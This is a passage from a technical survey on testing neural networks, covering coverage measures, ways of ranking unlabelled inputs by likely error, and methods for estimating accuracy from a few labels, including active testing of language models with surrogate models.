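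Coverage guidance did help slightly in a simpler search. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 random alterations to texts, and 1,589 of them caused errors. When they kept altering the texts that raised neuron coverage, the number was 1,604, and with three coverage measures together it was 2,045. This result may be more favourable than that of Harel-Canada and colleagues because the two studies added coverage to different search methods. Random alteration has no other guidance, so even a weak signal can improve it, whereas an attack is already designed to find errors, and a second goal can interfere with that.

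### Coverage follows variety

Coverage depends on how varied the inputs are. Pei and colleagues found that an image of a digit activated about 84 of a network's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

Ren and colleagues tested coverage as a measure of test adequacy on language models. They compared three test sets: 5,000 varied texts, 5,000 near-copies made by lightly altering a small subset of those texts, and a larger set of near-copies made the same way. For BERT, boundary coverage was 49.6% on the varied texts, 42.2% on the larger set of near-copies and 32.3% on the smaller one. Coverage ranked the sets in this order, as expected, in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text generation.

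Coverage also depended on the mix of classes. With t = 0.75, BERT's neuron coverage was 59.0% on 2,500 texts of one class, 67.5% on 5,000 texts of that class, and 83.0% on 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage followed this expected order in 30 of 33 comparisons. Most of the exceptions occurred at low thresholds, where even the smaller sets activated almost every neuron.

### Layer-wise coverage

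Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023 to avoid thresholds and to take account of how neurons vary together. For each pair of neurons i and j in a layer, it uses their covariance, which is large when their outputs vary widely and in step. With m neurons in a layer, the measure is:

NLC = Σ over layers (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ |cov(i, j)|

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a proper coverage measure because it can fall when inputs are added to a test set. Two members of the team had also developed surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but their objection is easy to check. If two test inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still contains both original inputs. When Ren and colleagues added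 texts that the model got wrong, NLC fell in all nine of their classification comparisons.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. In the example, the final score is 100 if +10 and −10 come first and 62.5 if +5 and −5 do. On real networks, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it cannot show what share of the testing is complete.

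They also question how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC, which was to assume that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage and score each measure by whether it gave more diverse sets higher values. Ren and colleagues made the same assumption in their tests of variety, so those tests show that coverage is a fair indicator of diversity, but not that it measures how well a set tests the network.

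### Measuring diversity directly

A tester who wants a varied test set can measure variety without looking inside the network under test. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, use geometric diversity. They pass each image through VGG-16, trained earlier on ImageNet, to get a list of features, and scale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the matrix F has one row of features per image, the diversity of the set is the determinant

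GD = det(F Fᵀ)

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are almost the same, it is 0.01. It is zero if the set contains an exact duplicate. It is also zero if there are more images than features, so the measure suits small sets.

In an earlier study, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that geometric diversity was better than coverage at revealing faults and took less time to compute. They counted faults by grouping mispredictions with similar image features. This way of counting may explain part of the advantage, because a test set spread out in feature space tends to reach more groups.

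Geometric diversity depends only on the images, so it is the same however accurate the network is. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend using such measures alongside structural ones, which take a lot of computation to update each time developers retrain the network.

### From coverage to accuracy

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on coverage-guided testing. According to the survey, the assumption behind this work is that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes finding errors more likely, but the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing remains an open challenge.

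Even a much better coverage measure would not give an accuracy figure if it recorded only whether the test inputs had reached each region at least once, because accuracy also depends on how often they do. Suppose a network is right on nine inputs and wrong on a tenth. A test set of 1,000 made up of one copy of the tenth input and at least one copy of each of the others has an accuracy of 99.9%. A set with 991 copies of the tenth input and one of each of the others has an accuracy of 0.9%. The two sets have identical neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and surprise coverage.

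Low coverage can still point to a gap in a test set. In the four-neuron example, no test input raised neuron C's output above 0.2. If 6% of the operational set raises it above 0.5, the test accuracy was measured without any inputs of that kind. The tester could treat those inputs as a separate stratum and label a random sample of them. If no operational input activates C either, the gap may not matter, because some combinations of neuron outputs may never occur with realistic inputs.

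## Experiments on ranking unlabelled inputs by likelihood of error

Coverage describes a test set as a whole, but a tester who can afford 100 labels has to pick 100 particular inputs. If the aim is to find mispredictions, the usual approach is prioritisation, which takes four steps:

1. Run the network on every input in the operational set.
2. Compute a selection score for each input to show how likely the network is to be wrong.
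3. Sort the inputs so that the likeliest mispredictions come first.
4. Label inputs from the top of the list until the budget runs out.

Only the last step needs labels, and running a network on inputs costs far less than labelling them. The methods differ mainly in how they score the inputs.

### Four scores from one output

The simplest scores use only the softmax probabilities pₖ. The table works them out for two outputs of a three-class network.

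| Score | Formula | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | largest p | 0.50 | 0.90 | lowest |
| Margin | largest p − second-largest p | 0.10 | 0.85 | lowest |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.94 | 0.39 | highest |
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ pₖ² | 0.58 | 0.185 | highest |

All four rank the first output ahead of the second. In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) explain their score as the chance that two independent random draws from the output probabilities give different classes. This chance is 58% for the first output and 18.5% for the second. They consider entropy almost equivalent, but prefer a sum of squares because it is simpler to compute.

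With two classes, the four scores always rank inputs in the same order, because each depends only on the larger probability. With three or more classes, they can disagree. For example, confidence and margin rank an input with output (0.5, 0.5, 0) as more likely to be misclassified than one with output (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), while entropy and DeepGini reverse that order because the second output spreads its probability over more classes.

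### Measuring the quality of an order

Researchers usually judge an order by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a measure from ordinary software testing. Despite the name, most of them count every misprediction as a fault. If k of n inputs are mispredictions, at positions o₁, …, oₖ in the list, then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

Suppose a list of ten inputs has mispredictions at positions 1 and 4. Its APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 80%. Even a perfect order would score only 90%, because finding two mispredictions takes two labels. In general, the maximum for k mispredictions among n inputs is 1 − k/(2n), so it is lower for less accurate networks.

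Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, instead count the mispredictions found so far after each label, add up these counts, and divide by the same sum for a perfect order.

| Positions of the two mispredictions | APFD | Rescaled APFD | Ratio to perfect order |
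|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (best) | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 80% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Random order, on average | 50% | 50% | 57.9% |
| 9 and 10 (worst) | 10% | 0% | 15.8% |

Figures on different scales are not comparable. The ratio can also make a poor method look good when the network makes many mistakes. For example, if the network mispredicts half the inputs, a random order scores about 67%.

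All three versions cover the whole list, although most testers will label only the top of it. *TestRank* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10,000 inputs with 2,000 mispredictions. With 100 labels, the best possible method finds 5% of the mispredictions and the worst finds none, so a very large difference in usefulness looks small. *TestRank* instead divides the number of mispredictions found by the number of labels or the total number of mispredictions, whichever is smaller, and averages this ratio over labelling budgets up to that total.

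### The first experiments

Byun and colleagues trained four networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a later extension of that collection. They compared entropy with surprise adequacy and a dropout score. For the dropout score, they ran each input 100 times, switching off different random neurons each time, then averaged the outputs and took the entropy of the average. The table gives the ratio to a perfect order, in percent.

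| Accuracy on EMNIST | Entropy | Dropout | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7% | 94.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| 89.7% | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| 86.1% | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| 72.9% | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.1 |

A random order would get between 51 and 58 on these networks, so all three scores work well. Using a hundred dropout runs instead of a single ordinary run improved the result by at most about 0.1 points.

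Dropout is more useful for networks without a softmax output. The team tested two such networks, which estimate an aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line as it taxis. Ranking images by how much the networks' answers varied across dropout runs gave scores of 86.2 and 77.6. One high-ranking image showed a runway intersection with no visible centre line.

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with coverage-based rankings on four image datasets, with two networks for each. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, DeepGini had a rescaled APFD of 0.984, compared with 0.658 for the best coverage-based ranking. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds, while one of the coverage-based rankings took more than nine hours.

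These were weak baselines. A coverage ranking typically picks whichever input covers the most new behaviour, but with an activation threshold of 0.75, just 22 of the 10,000 digits were enough to reach the maximum neuron coverage, after which no input covered anything new. Surprise adequacy had the same problem when Feng and colleagues turned it into a coverage measure, though Byun and colleagues had found it about as good as entropy when they ranked inputs directly by surprise.

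### Confident mispredictions

A score based on the network's uncertainty puts confident mispredictions near the bottom of the list. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the network was wrong on 400 of 1,000 uncertain inputs and 90 of 9,000 confident ones. Labelling the uncertain inputs first finds those 400 mispredictions, but if the order within each group is random, the next 1,000 labels find only about 10 more. The APFD is still 86%, so it barely reflects how late the 90 confident mispredictions are ranked. These could matter a great deal in a system that asks a person for help only when the network is uncertain.

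Several methods use additional evidence of error. One of them, PRIMA (2021), adapts mutation testing, in which engineers make small deliberate changes to a program. PRIMA makes many altered copies of both the network and the input, and records how often the answer changes. If 98 of 100 altered networks give the original answer for one photograph and only 60 do for another, the second photograph's answer is more suspect. A ranking model trained on labelled examples combines these results into a score.

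TestRank looks at similar inputs whose labels are already known. If the network was wrong on most of an image's neighbours, it may well be wrong on that image too, even with high confidence. The method works as follows:

1. A separate network, trained without labels, turns each image into a list of features.
2. A program links each image to the 100 images with the most similar features.
3. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, learns from the labelled images where the tested network tends to be wrong.
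4. A small classifier combines this information with the tested network's raw class scores to estimate the probability of a misprediction.

Li, Li and colleagues tested TestRank on three image collections. The table gives some of their results on their own measure, in percent. For some networks, they made the training data uneven, with more examples of some classes than others. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

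| Images and training data | Random | DeepGini | Neighbours only | TestRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random sample | 30.2 | 67.5 | 51.4 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 34.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 87.9 |
| SVHN, random sample | 10.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 66.1 |
| SVHN, uneven classes | 23.4 | 81.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |

The gain was larger for the networks with uneven training data. The team inspected one of these networks and found that many of its mispredictions were in two classes with too few training examples. Neighbours are good evidence in such cases because the mistakes lie close together.

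However, the comparison with DeepGini is uneven because TestRank also learned from labelled test images (8,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for SVHN), which DeepGini did not use. A tester with 8,000 labelled images drawn at random from the operational set can already estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point. TestRank is therefore more useful for finding further errors in a system with a long testing history than for a first test on new data.

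### Ambiguous and atypical inputs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, propose a method called DuFP that needs no labelled test inputs, but does need the labelled training data. It compares an input's features, taken from the layer before the output, with those of the training examples in each class. Let r be the distance from the input to its k-th nearest example in a class, where k is proportional to the size of the class. With d features, the estimated density of that class around the input is proportional to 1/rᵈ. DuFP turns these densities into two scores:

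- Ambiguity is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class.
- Atypicality is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.

Suppose the network classifies two photographs as cats, and the cat and dog classes are the same size. The first photograph is at distance 0.2 from the cats and 0.3 from the dogs, and the second is at 0.6 and 0.9. They are equally ambiguous because the ratio of the distances is the same, but the second is more atypical because it is three times as far from the cats. DuFP takes logarithms, rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, and usually weights ambiguity at 0.8 and atypicality at 0.2.

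The team tested six image or text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and a partly adversarial version. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 settings and the second-highest in the other four. Here are the APFD values, in percent, for five of the settings. DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Operational set | Confidence | Margin | Entropy | DeepGini | DuFP |
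|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| SVHN, clean | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| DBPedia, clean | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 95.6 |
| SVHN, half adversarial | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 65.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, half adversarial | 51.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 66.8 |

The four simple scores were within 1.4 points of each other in all 18 settings. On the partly adversarial SVHN images, they did no better than a random order, probably because the attacks produced many confident mispredictions. DuFP did much better on those images, but a crude ranking by neuron coverage scored 69.4, beating DuFP and the simple scores.

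None of the earlier specialised methods had a better average rank than margin and entropy, two simple scores that each averaged 5.8. PRIMA matched that average in the nine settings where it could run, but took between 32 and 71 minutes per collection. The simple scores took less than a tenth of a second, and DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes.

On ordinary data, the choice among the four simple scores hardly affects the number of mispredictions found. DuFP's advantage over DeepGini on clean data ranged from 0.5 to 4.9 points. This may justify using DuFP when each label is expensive and the tester has access to the training data and the network's internal features.

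### Answers that change during training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, look for inputs on which the network changed its answer during training. Their method, NCIP, takes its name from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class bunch tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. NCIP uses checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

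1. For each checkpoint, measure how evenly the weights of the last layer separate the classes.
2. Choose 30 checkpoints, including the final one, that differ as much as possible on this measure.
3. Run each input through all 30 and compare the outputs with the final network's output.
4. Add the average difference to 1 minus the final network's margin, after putting both on a common scale.

The difference between an earlier output p and the final output q is the total variation distance, ½ Σ|pₖ − qₖ|. If the final output is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and an earlier one was (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.4. An input can therefore move up the list even if its final output is confident, provided the network was undecided earlier.

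Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of dataset and network, and scored each ranking by its ratio to a perfect order, as Byun and colleagues did. On clean data, NCIP ranked the whole list best in 13 of the 14, with an average of 0.909 compared with 0.883 for DeepGini. The gain was only 0.001 for LeNet-5 on MNIST but 0.119 for one network that classified film reviews. Over the first 500 labels, a more realistic budget, NCIP was best in 9 of the 14.

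Most of the improvement comes from the choice of checkpoints. Without the neural-collapse criterion, the method averaged 0.888, barely above DeepGini. On adversarial images, NCIP averaged 0.937 over the whole list, second to a learned ranker with 0.946. Over the first 500 adversarial images, it averaged 0.962, slightly below DeepGini's 0.964, although Liu and colleagues describe it as second-best on these.

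A company that buys a finished network will rarely have the checkpoints, so NCIP is mainly for developers. NCIP also has to run each input 30 times, which took 374 seconds for the largest network, compared with 19 for the simple scores. Neither of the 2026 teams compared its method with the other's, and the methods' scales differ, so we cannot tell from these experiments which is better. The designers of every method here also chose the datasets and the methods to compare against, so tests by other teams are important.

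### Many mispredictions with one cause

Ranking mispredictions first can still waste labels if most of them have the same cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of ten inputs. The first contains seven mispredictions, many of them almost alike. The second contains only four, but each has a different cause, so developers learn more from it about what to repair.

Nobody can read the cause of a misprediction directly from a network's weights, so the team estimates the number of faults by clustering:

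1. Collect the mispredictions and use the image network VGG-16 to extract features from each.
2. Add the correct class and the predicted class to these features.
3. Compress the features into fewer dimensions.
4. Use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, to sort the mispredictions into clusters.
5. Count each cluster as one fault, after checking the clusters with statistical measures and by eye.

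The fault detection rate is the number of faults found divided by the budget or by the total number of faults, whichever is smaller. If the collection contains four faults, the second set of ten includes inputs from all of them and scores 100%. A set of three inputs with two mispredictions, both from the same fault, would score 1/3, or 33%.

The retraining results of Zhang and colleagues support this kind of grouping, but mispredictions in the same cluster may have different causes. Calculating the fault detection rate requires labels for the whole collection, so it suits experiments better than everyday testing. A tester can still cluster the mispredictions found among the inputs they have labelled, to avoid investigating the same problem repeatedly.

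DeepGD, the team's own selection method, tries to find different faults from the start. It looks for a set of inputs with both a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity, the measure of how far apart the images' features are. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so it uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with 700 random sets of the required size.
2. Combine pairs of sets, keeping the inputs with the highest DeepGini scores together.
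3. Replace a few inputs that have low scores and add little diversity.
4. Keep the sets that offer the best combinations of uncertainty and diversity, and repeat for 300 rounds.
5. From the final sets that no other set beats on both goals, choose the one closest to the highest uncertainty and highest diversity found.

The team tested DeepGD on six combinations of network and image collection. The table shows average fault detection rates across the six.

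| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |

Most of the improvement over random selection comes from uncertainty alone, and diversity adds two or three points to the result for confidence. Even that gain may overstate DeepGD's advantage, because DeepGD chooses inputs using the same VGG-16 features that the team uses to count faults.

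Confidence and DeepGini are nearly equal on APFD, but they differ in how many faults they help find. For the small network LeNet-1 on MNIST, labelling 100 inputs chosen by confidence revealed 41% of the possible faults, compared with 28% for 100 inputs chosen by DeepGini. The choice of simple score therefore matters more for finding varied problems than the APFD results suggest.

Liu and colleagues count faults more simply, treating each pair of correct and predicted classes as one type. For one network, with 5% of the CIFAR-100 test images labelled, NCIP found 374 types and DeepGini found 360. This count needs no clustering, but it treats every cat mistaken for a dog as the same type of fault, whether the cause was a blurred photograph or an unusual breed.

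## Experiments on estimating accuracy from a few chosen labels

A list that puts likely mispredictions first is a poor sample for measuring accuracy. Researchers have tried two ways of choosing inputs that give a better estimate than the same number of randomly chosen ones. One is to build a small set that resembles the whole operational set. The other is to over-sample likely errors and then use weights to correct for the over-sampling.

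In most of the experiments, researchers take a labelled benchmark, hide the labels, let a method choose about 30 to 800 inputs to label, and compare its estimate with the true accuracy. They usually repeat this many times and average the squared error. With random sampling, the squared error halves when the number of labels doubles, so a method with half the squared error of random sampling needs about half as many labels to reach the same error.

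This design can't show how a method would perform on data as unfamiliar as a new deployment can bring, because people have already collected and labelled every input in a benchmark. Most of the pools below came from the same collection as the training data, sometimes with artificial corruption. Correctly weighted random draws give an unbiased estimate on any pool, but the number of labels they save depends on how well the selection score works on that pool.

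### Matching the operational set

Random samples vary partly because they contain different kinds of input in the wrong proportions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, tried to remove this part of the variance. Let H be 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let Z be some feature of the input. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

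The last term comes from differences in accuracy between kinds of input, and it disappears if the sample has the same mix of Z as the pool. Suppose half the photographs in a pool were taken in daytime and half at night, and the network is right on 99% of the daytime photographs and 60% of the night ones. A sample with exactly half of each gives an estimate with 23% less variance than a random sample of the same size.

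Confidence is the obvious feature for choosing which inputs to label. Li and colleagues took 20% of their labelled inputs from the most confident 80% of the test data, 40% from the next 10%, and 40% from the least confident 10%. For three ordinary digit classifiers, the squared error of the accuracy estimate was 20% to 38% of that from random sampling. They then trained three networks on digits with two classes swapped, such as 8 and 0, which made the networks wrong about a fifth of the time. For these networks, the squared error was 2.9 to 3.8 times that from random sampling.

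Sampling theory predicts a failure of this size. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, this split of the labels multiplies the variance by 0.8²/0.2 + 2 × 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

Their preferred method, cross-entropy-based sampling (CES), instead uses the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, just before the output:

1. Divide each neuron's output range into 20 sections, and record the share of the operational set that falls in each.
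2. Start the sample with 30 random inputs.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs, and add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the operational set.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, then use the accuracy on the sample as the estimate.

The measure of closeness is the cross-entropy, −Σ P(z) ln Q(z), averaged over the neurons. P(z) is the share of the operational set in section z, and Q(z) is the share of the sample. Suppose a neuron has only two sections, which hold 80% and 20% of the operational set. A sample split 80/20 has a cross-entropy of 0.50, the lowest possible. A 90/10 split has 0.54, and a 50/50 split has 0.69.

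The team ran 20 experiments with digits, ImageNet photographs and pictures from a car's camera. Some of the images had blocked patches, altered lighting or low resolution. CES had between 38% and 71% of the squared error of random sampling, so it needed roughly half as many labels for the same error. The gain was smallest for the most accurate network, which was right 98.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, but their argument requires the sample to match the operational set on all the neurons jointly. A sample of a hundred inputs cannot do that, and the algorithm matches only one neuron at a time. Later results also show a typical sign of bias, an error that falls little as labels are added. In *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested CES on photographs of house numbers. Its error fell only from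 5.8 points with 50 labels to 4.7 with 180, while the error of random sampling fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

### PACE and typical examples

Chen and colleagues proposed a method of their own, PACE, which chooses inputs without any randomness:

1. Describe each input by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer.
2. Group similar inputs with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, which leaves unusual inputs outside every cluster.
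3. Spend 80% of the labels on the clusters, in proportion to their size, and choose the most typical inputs in each.
4. Spend the other 20% on the unusual inputs, each time choosing the one farthest from those already chosen.

The table gives average errors, in percentage points, over 24 combinations of network and test set. The test sets include speech commands, steering angles and partly adversarial images.

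| Labels | Random | CES | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 180 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

CES did no better than random sampling overall, in contrast to the results of Li and colleagues. PACE's error is about 40% lower than that of random sampling, after correcting for a difference in how the errors were calculated. Its uncorrected error is about half as large, but this is the absolute error of a single run, while the figures for random sampling and CES are the root mean square of 50 runs. If errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is only about 80% of the root mean square, so a method no better than random sampling would look about 20% better.

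PACE provides no standard error, and more labels can make its estimate worse. For one network on partly adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the estimate's error was 0.9 percentage points with 50 labels and 7.1 with 110. PACE also always draws a fifth of the sample from unusual inputs, even if they make up a twentieth or half of the operational set, so the sample's plain accuracy can be biased.

### DeepEST and the search for errors

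*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method designed to find many errors and estimate accuracy at the same time. It draws the first input at random. Each later draw has an 80% chance of favouring suspicious inputs, for example those with confidence below 0.7, and a 20% chance of being completely random. DeepEST weights each new error by the inverse of its selection probability. The random draws prevent an unexpected error from counting for more than about five times what it would in a random sample.

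The team tested several suspicion scores on five networks, with 200 labels and 30 runs each. The table compares random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one that uses confidence alone and one that combines it with distance-based surprise adequacy. The last two columns give the squared error as a multiple of random sampling's.

| Images and true accuracy | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Squared error: confidence | Squared error: combined |
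|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Digits, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Guerriero and colleagues report that DeepEST found 5 to 30 times more mispredictions than existing methods. This holds for the confidence-based version on the three most accurate networks. On the other two networks, that version found only two to three times as many as random sampling. A much larger gain was impossible on CIFAR-100, because random sampling already found 57 mispredictions among 200 labelled examples.

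The version that found the most errors gave worse accuracy estimates than random sampling on all five networks. On the more accurate CIFAR-10 network, its squared error was about what 28 random labels would give. The combined version found fewer errors but estimated accuracy better than random sampling on three of the five networks. With only 30 runs, chance can easily change one of these ratios by a third, so ratios close to 1 don't reliably show a difference.

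### The DeepSample comparison

In DeepSample, Guerriero and colleagues compared DeepEST, CES and random sampling with five new methods. They tested nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, with budgets from 50 to 800 labels. Some of the new methods use a selection score to divide the pool into groups, and some use it to set each input's chance of selection. One of them, RHC sampling, splits the pool at random into as many groups as there are labels in the budget, then draws one input from each with a probability proportional to the input's score.

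The team found no consistent difference between most of the methods and random sampling in how accurate their estimates were. DeepEST and a two-stage method gave less accurate estimates than random sampling. The methods differed much more in how many mispredictions they found. The table gives the averages for 200 labels, with selection scores based on confidence.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
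|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Stratified by confidence | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Probability proportional to 1 − confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| RHC sampling | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

On MNIST, drawing inputs in proportion to 1 − confidence found almost five times as many errors as random sampling, usually with little or no loss of precision in the accuracy estimate. This is useful to a tester who also wants examples of errors. Similarly, in the earlier example of a pool with 1,000 uncertain and 9,000 confident inputs, drawing in proportion to the true probability of error had the same standard error as random sampling, but it would find about 66 errors in 200 draws instead of 10.

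When only the estimate mattered, stratified sampling was the most reliable choice. It ranked in the top three in 22 of 24 comparisons, though often by small margins. CES again showed signs of bias, as its error for two of the three CIFAR-100 networks was lowest with 100 or 200 labels rather than with 800.

The operational sets were large, but they came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment tests sampling when the network's confidence is fairly trustworthy. The results of the team's own two-stage method show what can happen when that confidence is less trustworthy. The spikes mentioned earlier were so large that, for two of the three MNIST networks, the method did better with 50 labels than with 800.

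### Active testing with a surrogate

A network's own confidence is a poor guide to its confident mistakes. In active testing, Kossen and colleagues add a surrogate, a second model that predicts what the correct labels will be. To estimate accuracy, they select each input with a probability proportional to

1 − (surrogate's probability for the network's answer)

For example, suppose a network is 95% confident that a photograph shows a cat, but the surrogate gives "cat" a probability of only 30%. The photograph's score is 0.7, rather than the 0.05 it would get from the network's own confidence, so it is much more likely to be labelled.

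The full procedure trains the surrogate, draws an input, gets its label, retrains the surrogate with that label and repeats. LURE then corrects for the unequal selection probabilities, so even a poor surrogate does not bias the estimate.

A good surrogate makes different mistakes from the network under test. Kossen and colleagues found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, can help evaluate neural networks, and that averaging several networks also worked well. On image collections such as Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, the method estimated the average loss more precisely than using the same number of randomly chosen labels. Retraining the surrogate helped most when data were very scarce.

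In *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), Kossen and colleagues later used the surrogate to compute the estimate itself. For accuracy, the estimate is the average probability that the surrogate gives to the network's answers over the whole pool. If the pool has three inputs and these probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the estimated accuracy is 70%. New labels affect the estimate only by improving the surrogate, so the method chooses the inputs whose labels are expected to improve it most. This avoids the large weights that make LURE unstable, but any systematic error in the surrogate's probabilities carries over to the estimate.

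### Testing large language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada and colleagues avoid this with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For most tasks, they put 50 randomly chosen labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then leave the surrogate unchanged, so it processes each input in the pool only once.

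They estimated log loss instead of accuracy. Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than an uncertain one. The selection score is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's probabilities and those of the target, the model under test. Suppose the target gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the surrogate also gives 0.9, the score is 0.33. If the surrogate gives only 0.2, the score is 1.86, so the review is almost six times as likely to be chosen. To prevent extreme weights, the team kept each input's probability of selection to at least a tenth of what it would be under random sampling.

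The main experiments used four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and of financial news, telling subjective from objective sentences, and detecting hate speech. The models tested were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, with and without examples in the prompt. Compared with random sampling, active testing typically reduced the squared error by 25% to 50%, with a median reduction of 32%. A 32% reduction is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels for the same error, but with the same number of labels it makes the typical error only 18% smaller.

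The team emphasises that a small surrogate can be used to evaluate a target ten times its size. Their detailed results suggest that a surrogate's accuracy matters more than its size. The table gives the squared error with 100 labels as a percentage of the error from random sampling, and includes a harder task, the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. All the surrogates had examples in their prompts.

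| Task | 70B target without examples, 7B surrogate | 70B target with examples, 7B surrogate | 7B target with examples, 70B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 70 | 62 | 30 |
| Film reviews | 49 | 87 | 68 |
| Subjective sentences | 72 | 125 | 28 |
| Hate speech | 74 | 114 | 64 |
| MMLU | 129 | 123 | 43 |

Without examples, the large target was a poor classifier. It got 26% of the financial news right, while the small surrogate, with examples, got 91%. The surrogate was more accurate than the target on the first four tasks in that column, and it helped on all four. On MMLU, the surrogate got only 42% right, compared with the target's 61%, and it made the estimate worse than random sampling did. When the target also had examples, it was more accurate than the surrogate on every task, and the surrogate helped on only two of the five. On the subjective sentences, the correlation between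 the selection scores and the target's actual losses was close to zero.

Someone testing the best model available has no better model to use as a surrogate, and the results for surrogates less accurate than the target suggest that the gain may then be below average. A less accurate surrogate from another model family may still help. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, was less accurate than the large target but reduced the squared error for that target with examples on MMLU by 17%.

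The fixed surrogate also works badly with active surrogate estimators, because the estimate stays the same however many labels the tester collects. Berrada and colleagues found that LURE was usually much more accurate in this setting.

### Judging a single run

A tester usually runs active testing only once, so Berrada and colleagues developed the resampling method described earlier. Its nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time. The method's estimates of the squared error were unreliable with fewer than 100 labels, but with more labels the intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time in most settings. These intervals do not give a range for the model's loss.

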